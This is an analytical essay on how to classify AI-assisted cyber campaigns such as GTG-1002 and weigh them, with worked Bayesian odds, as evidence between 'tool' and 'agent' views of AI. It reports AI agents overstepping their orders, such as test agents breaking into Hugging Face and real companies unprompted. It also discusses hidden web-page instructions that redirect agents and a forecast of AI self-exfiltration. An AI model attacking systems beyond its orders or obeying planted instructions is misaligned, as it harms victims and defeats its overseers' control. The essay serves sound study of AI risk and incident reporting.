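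The most likely place to find a case is the AI companies' logs. GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in 2026, wrote a file defining the scope of the attack for each target. Anthropic could compare those files with what the agents did. It could also search other attackers' sessions for complaints, cancelled jobs and instructions to undo something.

The table sorts the known cases by the operator's intentions and by whether the AI kept to its orders. The placement of Anthropic's test incidents is open to dispute because Anthropic's instructions set no explicit limits. Someone who blames the test environment could move at least some of these incidents one column to the left.

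| | AI acted within its orders | AI went beyond its orders |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious operator** | GTG-1002, GTG-2002 and the campaigns of 2026, as far as the published accounts show | No documented case |
| **Benign operator** | Most of AISI's 122 runs; arguably the OpenAI model that attacked a real website with the same name as its practice target | The Hugging Face intrusion; the ten AISI runs with unsanctioned actions; Anthropic's four test incidents, with some dispute; the agents that probed public data providers |

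## Classifying a campaign and weighing it as evidence

People who keep records of AI harms usually give each case a short label, such as "malicious use" or "malfunction". Few labeling schemes have a place for hybrid cases such as GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign in which people started and intended the harm while an AI system largely chose and carried out the steps. A case's label is also a poor guide to how far the case should change anyone's mind, so label totals are weak support for either the tool view or the agent view.

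### The labels that GTG-1002 receives

The causal taxonomy in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks, records whether a human or an AI caused a harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. Kumar and colleagues note that an MIT team also applies causal categories to real cases from the AI Incident Database. The natural label for GTG-1002 is "human, intentional, after release", because the spies chose the victims and wanted their secrets. But the taxonomy defines a harm as intentional if it is the expected result of pursuing a goal, without specifying whose goal. Someone classifying the campaign who focused on Claude's part in the break-ins could therefore defend the label "AI, intentional", which would put GTG-1002 in the same category as Agent-4, the disloyal system in the scenario AI 2027.

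The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It discusses cyberattacks under malicious use, so GTG-1002 belongs there. Malfunctions include both loss of control and ordinary unreliability, so an AI that attacked a company for its own reasons would fall into the same category as a chatbot that gets its facts wrong. This grouping is reasonable for a policy review, but it obscures the distinction that matters most to the agent view.

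Anthropic also treats the campaign as misuse. The team that found it exists to investigate "real world cases of misuse", so anything it reports is likely to have a human attacker. When Claude models broke into real companies during tests in 2026, Anthropic published the results separately from its threat intelligence reports. Someone who counted only those reports would find only misuse and miss cases like these.

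In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) sort harm by AI agents according to the operator's intent. If the operator meant no harm, they record whether the failure came from the agent, the operator's configuration or something in the environment, such as hidden instructions on a web page. If the operator was malicious, they record what the agent attacked. They class GTG-1002 as intentional harm to systems, along with the case of a lone hacker who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. They class the Hugging Face intrusion as unintentional harm.

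This scheme leaves a gap in hybrid cases because it records the source of a failure only for benign operators. Suppose Claude had attacked a hospital that the spies wanted left alone. The case would still count as intentional harm to systems, although nobody had intended that attack. Chocron and colleagues divided cases this way because they were designing a method of tracing an agent to its owner's account, which malicious owners will try to defeat. Knowing the owner's intent is enough for that purpose, but not for judging whose goals the agent pursued at each step.

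The Agent Incident Registry gives each case several labels. Under its coding rules, GTG-1002 is an "in the wild" event with real harm, in which the agent was semi-autonomous. Its vector, the registry's term for how an incident began, is misuse. Because the operators approved the main steps, a curator could also mark the agent's role as debatable, as curators did for 113 of the 487 records. Of these labels, the vector comes closest to recording goal origin. Another vector, autonomous action with no adversary, seems to fit the Hugging Face intrusion. But if an agent departed from a criminal's task halfway through, the vector would presumably still be misuse, because the incident began that way.

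| Scheme | Label for GTG-1002 | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human, intentional, after release | How much of the attack the AI carried out |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious use | How much of the attack the AI carried out |
| Chocron and colleagues | Intentional harm to systems | Whether the AI kept to its orders |
| Agent Incident Registry | In the wild, agent acted, semi-autonomous, misuse | Who chose the organisations, and whether any step departed from the orders |

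### Recording goal origin and autonomy separately

Almost every scheme correctly labels GTG-1002 as misuse, but gives the same label to a fraudster who has a chatbot write one convincing email. The label doesn't show how much the AI did. In GTG-1002, it searched networks for hours, wrote exploits and decided which accounts to try. A count of labels would include both cases as support for the tool view, without showing that GTG-1002 was harder for the strict version of that view to explain.

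A database that grades only autonomy makes the opposite mistake. It would put GTG-1002 beside the Replit agent that disobeyed instructions, and a reader may conclude that Claude was escaping its operators' control. Using two separate fields prevents both errors.

| Case | Common single label | Goal origin | Operational autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes a phishing email | Misuse | The fraudster | Low |
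| GTG-1002 | Misuse | The spies | High between approval points |
| The Cairn campaign of 2026 | Misuse | The hacker | Very high |
| The Hugging Face intrusion | Malfunction or accident | OpenAI's test, with an attack that the agents added | Very high |

The first three cases differ only in autonomy. The Cairn campaign and the Hugging Face intrusion were similarly autonomous but differed in where the decision to attack came from. A single label can record at most one of these differences.

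There is some evidence that the fields vary separately. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure between people and AI agents. They recorded autonomy separately, as either low or high, and found all 12 kinds at both levels. We therefore can't safely infer the type of failure from the autonomy grade, although the two may still be related, since some kinds may be much more common at one level.

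Wang and colleagues' two levels also show how much a grade depends on the scale. They count autonomy as low only if the user takes part in each of the agent's contributions. If the user only delegates, approves or observes, they count it as high. GTG-1002 would therefore get the top grade on this scale, although the Agent Incident Registry's rules put it one grade below the top. It might not qualify for their collection, which covers breakdowns between agents and people, because Claude mostly worked as the spies wanted.

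Goal origin is harder to record than autonomy because it can change during an incident. Pustozerova and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts on how to report security incidents involving agents, note that an action may come from the initial prompt or from the agent's own reasoning, and that outside data can influence either. They recommend recording what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, and who delegated what to whom. European law already requires logs for some AI systems, kept for at least six months, but they note that it doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory or delegation. Without these details, an investigator can usually tell who started an attack but may not know why the agent later chose a particular victim.

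A useful record of GTG-1002 would give the goal origin of each important choice. It would name the spies as the origin of the main aim and the list of organisations, and Claude as the origin of many of the smaller aims that served that aim. For the choice of credentials and machines, the entry would have to be "mostly Claude, with some approvals", because Anthropic's account isn't precise enough to support a more specific one.

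### How far GTG-1002 should move someone

A well-kept record still doesn't settle how strongly the case supports either view. That depends on how likely each view made it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence on one view ÷ chance of the evidence on the other)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If an event is equally likely under both views, the ratio is one and the odds stay the same, however dramatic the event is.

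Suppose someone considers the loose tool view and the loose agent view equally likely and ignores other possibilities. Suppose also that in early 2025 a supporter of the tool view would have put the chance of a campaign like GTG-1002 within the year at 60 percent, and a supporter of the agent view at 80 percent. These figures are illustrative, since neither camp published any. Once the campaign happened, the even odds would become 80 to 60, or about 57 percent for the agent view and 43 percent for the tool view. If the two estimates were swapped, the tool view would gain by the same small amount.

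Some sceptics would put both figures high. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* calls Anthropic's claims "not especially surprising", because programmers already used Claude Code widely and much of the work in a cyberattack resembles programming. The article offers this as a criticism of Anthropic's announcement, but it is also a good reason to expect the campaign to change the odds very little.

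A different event could move them a long way, such as an agent that keeps breaking into companies after the attacker tells it to stop. If a supporter of the tool view had given this a 5 percent chance within some period, and a supporter of the agent view 30 percent, the event would be six times as likely under the agent view. Even odds would then move to about 86 percent for the agent view and 14 percent for the tool view. The size of the shift depends on the ratio between the two predictions, so an event can be strong evidence even if both sides thought it unlikely.

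These calculations treat the event as certain, but the public has only a report of it. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that Anthropic would publish a report like the one on GTG-1002 if the AI had done most of the work, and a 30 percent chance if the AI had done much less. The chance of seeing the report is then 66 percent on the tool view (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) and 78 percent on the agent view. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.18, and even odds shift only to 54 percent for the agent view and 46 percent for the tool view.

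Unreliable reporting weakens evidence for rare events more. With the same figures for reliability, a report of the agent that wouldn't stop has a 33 percent chance on the tool view and a 48 percent chance on the agent view. The ratio drops from six to about 1.5, so a reader who started at even odds would move to 59 to 41 in favor of the agent view, instead of 86 to 14. Most such reports would be wrong, because there would be few real events and many opportunities for a false report. A disclosure that claimed to settle the dispute would therefore need much better evidence than Anthropic published in November 2025.

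### Five reports of one campaign

GTG-1002 appears in Anthropic's full report, its web summary, The Wall Street Journal's article, Logan Graham's testimony to Congress and MITRE's catalogue. These count as one piece of evidence, because the repeated accounts add nothing new about the campaign. Counting them as five would mean raising 1.33 to the fifth power, which gives 4.2. That would move even odds to 81 to 19 and make weak evidence look fairly strong.

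The error is using the same ratio each time. Once Anthropic had published its report, supporters of both views would have expected newspapers and databases to repeat it. The ratio for each later report should therefore compare how likely that report was on each view, given the earlier ones. If it was 95 percent likely on the tool view and 97 percent on the agent view, the ratio is 1.02. The original report and four later ones then have a combined ratio of 1.45, which moves even odds to 59 to 41 in favor of the agent view. Even that shift is too large if the later reports contain no independent checking.

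Readers can sometimes recognise dependent reports by their shared mistakes. Technology Magazine (2026) still repeated in January that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, two months after Anthropic corrected the figure. Other outlets altered what they repeated. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), which relied on the company's report and The Wall Street Journal, presented Anthropic's estimate of 80–90 percent of tactical work as 80–90 percent of the "intrusion lifecycle". A reader who found the percentage in both reports might think two organisations had measured it.

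Databases deal with this by merging reports. Kumar and colleagues removed 115 duplicates from 602 candidate records, leaving 487. They count a campaign once even if it has many victims or produces many malicious files. This keeps five articles about one campaign from being counted as five incidents, but it doesn't make the remaining records independent, since one company or research team may be the source of many of them.

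Anthropic's own series needs similar care. Its threat reports of March, August and November 2025 and September 2026 cover different campaigns, so the later ones add information. But the same team found the cases, chose which to publish and used its own definition of autonomy. In August 2025 Anthropic suggested that its cases "likely reflect consistent patterns of behaviour across all frontier AI models". That was a sensible guess, and campaigns that used other models have since given it some support, but Anthropic can't tell from Claude's logs what attackers do with a competitor's model.

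Independent investigators have since found other campaigns. The Cairn break-ins are better evidence than another article about GTG-1002, because several victims acknowledged incidents. They make it more certain that AI can do most of the work of an intrusion, but they do less to show which of the two views is right. By the autumn of 2026, supporters of both views expected more such campaigns, so each new one has a likelihood ratio close to one unless the AI does something that only one side expected.

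### Which versions the campaigns hurt

The strict and loose versions of each view gave different predictions, so the table repeats the exercise with all four versions, each starting at 25 percent. The chances are again illustrative. The two pieces of evidence from GTG-1002 are that the AI did most of the work and chose many of the methods, and that nobody reported a departure from the operators' wishes.

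| Version | Chance that AI does most of the work | Chance of no reported departure, given that | Chance of both | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict tool view | 15% | 99% | 15% | 8% |
| Loose tool view | 60% | 95% | 57% | 30% |
| Loose agent view | 80% | 85% | 68% | 36% |
| Strict agent view, applied to present systems | 80% | 60% | 48% | 26% |

The strict tool view loses about two thirds of its share, and the other views' shares change little. On the strict tool view, an AI would stop, or repeat its last instructions, when nobody was directing it. But Claude spent hours working out routes through networks it had never seen. GTG-2002, the extortion campaign of the same year, is somewhat weaker evidence against the strict tool view, because the criminal seems to have kept giving directions. The Cairn campaign is probably stronger evidence against it, because the hacker's instructions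 were under 100 characters, too short to contain the methods the agents used.

A defender of the strict tool view could reply that 15 percent is too low, because if a scaffold with a loop in it counts as a human instruction, the spies were directing Claude all along. Raising the figure to 50 percent would leave the strict tool view with a share of 22 percent, hardly less than it started with. But the strict view would then allow nearly everything the loose version allows, and the two would differ mostly in wording.

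The loose agent view comes out slightly ahead only because of the assumption that its supporters expected more capable AI in 2025, which has little to do with agency. If supporters of both loose views had given a 70 percent chance of AI doing most of the work, the absence of departures would have put the loose tool view ahead, by 53 to 47. Someone can believe that AI will improve very quickly and also that it will go on serving whoever directs it. For that person, GTG-1002 provides evidence about the speed of progress but almost none about where goals come from.

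The strict agent view is the hardest to score because its supporters disagree about when AI systems will develop harmful goals. Anyone who expected the systems of 2025 to have them already should be a little less confident after the campaigns. AI 2027 puts the first such goals in 2027, which implies a much higher chance of no departure, perhaps 95 percent. With that figure, the strict agent view would finish with 35 percent, more than any other version. An obedient AI is odd support for a prediction of disobedience, and the view would gain only because AI 2027 also predicted that AI would be good at hacking.

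### What each side predicted and has said since

Both camps described parts of the campaign beforehand. In AI 2027, a fictional model is already good at hacking by late 2025. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that people would be frightened by AI hacking before AI bioterrorism. He gave this as his own opinion, not the team's.

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) tries to make predictions about hacking measurable. He defines an AI's hacking horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a top five-person team would need, that the AI can complete with a 50% success rate. GTG-1002 can't be used to test a forecast in this form because Anthropic published neither a success rate for comparable tasks nor the time skilled people would have needed for them. Dean covers attacks by governments and escapes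 by AI separately, so he does not treat skilful hacking as a sign that an AI has escaped human control.

AI 2027 did not predict how the campaign came about. In its scenario, Chinese spies steal the model they want, and much of Dean's supplement covers how companies might prevent such thefts. The group behind GTG-1002 did not need to steal anything from Anthropic, because it could connect an ordinary commercial product to its own scaffold and lie about who was using it.

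Narayanan and Kapoor, the main proponents of the tool view, came closer on this point, since the attacker in their phishing example splits the job into harmless-looking tasks, much as the spies did. But they did not predict that an AI would carry an intrusion through a victim's network for hours. According to AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 but expected AI to help attackers evade detection and work at larger scale. GTG-1002 is compatible with that forecast because people still approved the main steps.

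The agent camp predicted the AI's ability better than the tool camp did, but was worse at predicting the attackers' method. Neither camp predicted the whole campaign or gave it a probability, so the 60 and 80 percent figures could easily be wrong by ten points in either direction.

Neither camp seems to have treated the campaigns as an important test since then. The clearest opportunity came in February 2026, when Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compared their scenario with events. They judged that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. On hacking, they wrote that AI seemed very strong at assisting people but that it was "unclear how good AIs are on their own". They did not mention GTG-1002 or GTG-2002, though Anthropic had already published both cases.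 Their judgement suggests that they did not see either case as proof that AI can hack independently, and it is more modest than some of Anthropic's own phrases.

The same post contains an example of recording goal origin. AI 2027 had predicted that AI systems in ordinary use would cause no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, counting only incidents that users had not encouraged. Even with this rule written in advance, Lifland and Kokotajlo could not decide whether the prediction failed when xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", because the episode was a hybrid of users' prompting and the system's own behaviour.

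Critics of the idea that AI acts for itself have said more about the Hugging Face intrusion than about the campaigns. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls the intrusion a story about poor engineering practice. She argues that OpenAI benefits from attributing to its models "autonomy or intent where it doesn't exist". The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes it with sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents to be expected in complicated, tightly connected systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* instead lists the intrusion as its first documented indication of loss of control.

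Khlaaf is probably right that better containment would have stopped the agents, and what investigators found is compatible with her claim that the agents had no intent. But her claim that they had no autonomy conflicts with those findings, at least in the operational sense, because the agents picked Hugging Face as a target without any person suggesting it.

The disagreement shows how an event can lose its force as evidence when one side revises what its view predicted. Suppose that before July 2026 a supporter of the tool view would have given such an intrusion a 5 percent chance and a supporter of the agent view 30 percent. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should then have moved to 86 percent for the agent view and 14 percent for the tool view. If the tool view's supporter now says that accidents like this were always to be expected, the earlier figure should perhaps have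 been 20 percent, and the split moves only to 60 and 40. This revision may be honest, since people often don't work out what their view implies until something happens. Supporters of the agent view can make the same adjustment when an AI behaves well. Both sides can avoid the problem by writing down their estimates before the next case.

### Observations that would separate the views

Three kinds of AI behaviour would be much more informative than another intrusion in which the AI follows its operator's instructions. The table gives illustrative chances that investigators will find a well-documented example of each in an attacker's operation within a year.

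| Observation | Version of the agent view it would support | Chance on the loose tool view | Chance on that agent view | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks an organisation outside the attacker's written limits | Loose | 20% | 40% | 67 to 33 |
| The AI keeps attacking after the attacker has told it to stop | Loose or strict | 5% | 30% | 86 to 14 |
| The AI pursues the same unrequested aim for unrelated attackers | Strict | 1% | 15% | 94 to 6 |

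An attack on a target the operator didn't order is the weakest of these signs because it can have ordinary explanations. An agent may confuse two companies with similar names, or follow a shared login into a supplier's network without noticing that it has left the victim's. The scaffold may also add targets automatically. Such an attack should count as evidence for the agent view only if the records show that the AI knew the organisation was off limits and attacked it because doing so would help with the task. OpenAI's agents showed something like this awareness at Hugging Face, but they were working for a benign operator.

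Activity that continues against the operator's wishes would be harder to dismiss as evidence of AI agency. An investigator would first have to check that the order to stop had reached every copy of the model and that no scheduled job was restarting them. A third party could also be responsible. Chocron and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads hidden instructions on a web page and begins sending data to whoever wrote them. A victim could plant such instructions to sabotage an attacker, whose agent would then appear to be acting on its own while following the victim's instructions. The goal origin would still be human, but it would not be the person who started the agent.

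Aims that persist across operators would be the best evidence for the strict agent view. If copies of one model were working for a French activist, a Russian spy and an extortionist, and all of them quietly set aside stolen computing capacity for a purpose nobody had requested, the operators could hardly be the source. Dean's forecast includes an extreme example, an AI that copies itself out of the servers its developers meant it to stay on. A tendency that appears under every operator isn't enough. Claude may exaggerate its findings for everyone, but that looks like a habit rather than an aim. The evidence for an aim is much stronger if the AI finds another way to reach the same result after the operator blocks the first.

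AI companies are in the best position to look, since they can compare the sessions of unrelated attackers. They would need to examine the orders, the model's reasoning and the scaffold's messages together. Outsiders could help in some cases. Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as a law-enforcement agency, place distinctive content where an agent will read it, on the victim's behalf. It would then ask the AI company to search its logs from a narrow period for that content. The search would identify the account behind the attack, and investigators could compare the agent's actions with the owner's instructions. This method wouldn't work for attackers who run a model on their own machines.

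The same search could produce evidence for the tool view. Suppose an AI company examined a thousand malicious sessions in which the attacker had set clear limits or cancelled a job. Suppose also that the chance of finding at least one genuine departure was 10 percent on the loose tool view and 60 percent on the agent view. Finding none would be 90 percent likely on the tool view and 40 percent likely on the agent view, so starting from even odds, the probability of the tool view would rise from 50 to 69 percent. That is a larger shift than GTG-1002 can justify in either direction. The result would be much weaker evidence if the attackers had never set any limits, because the agents would have had no orders to disobey.
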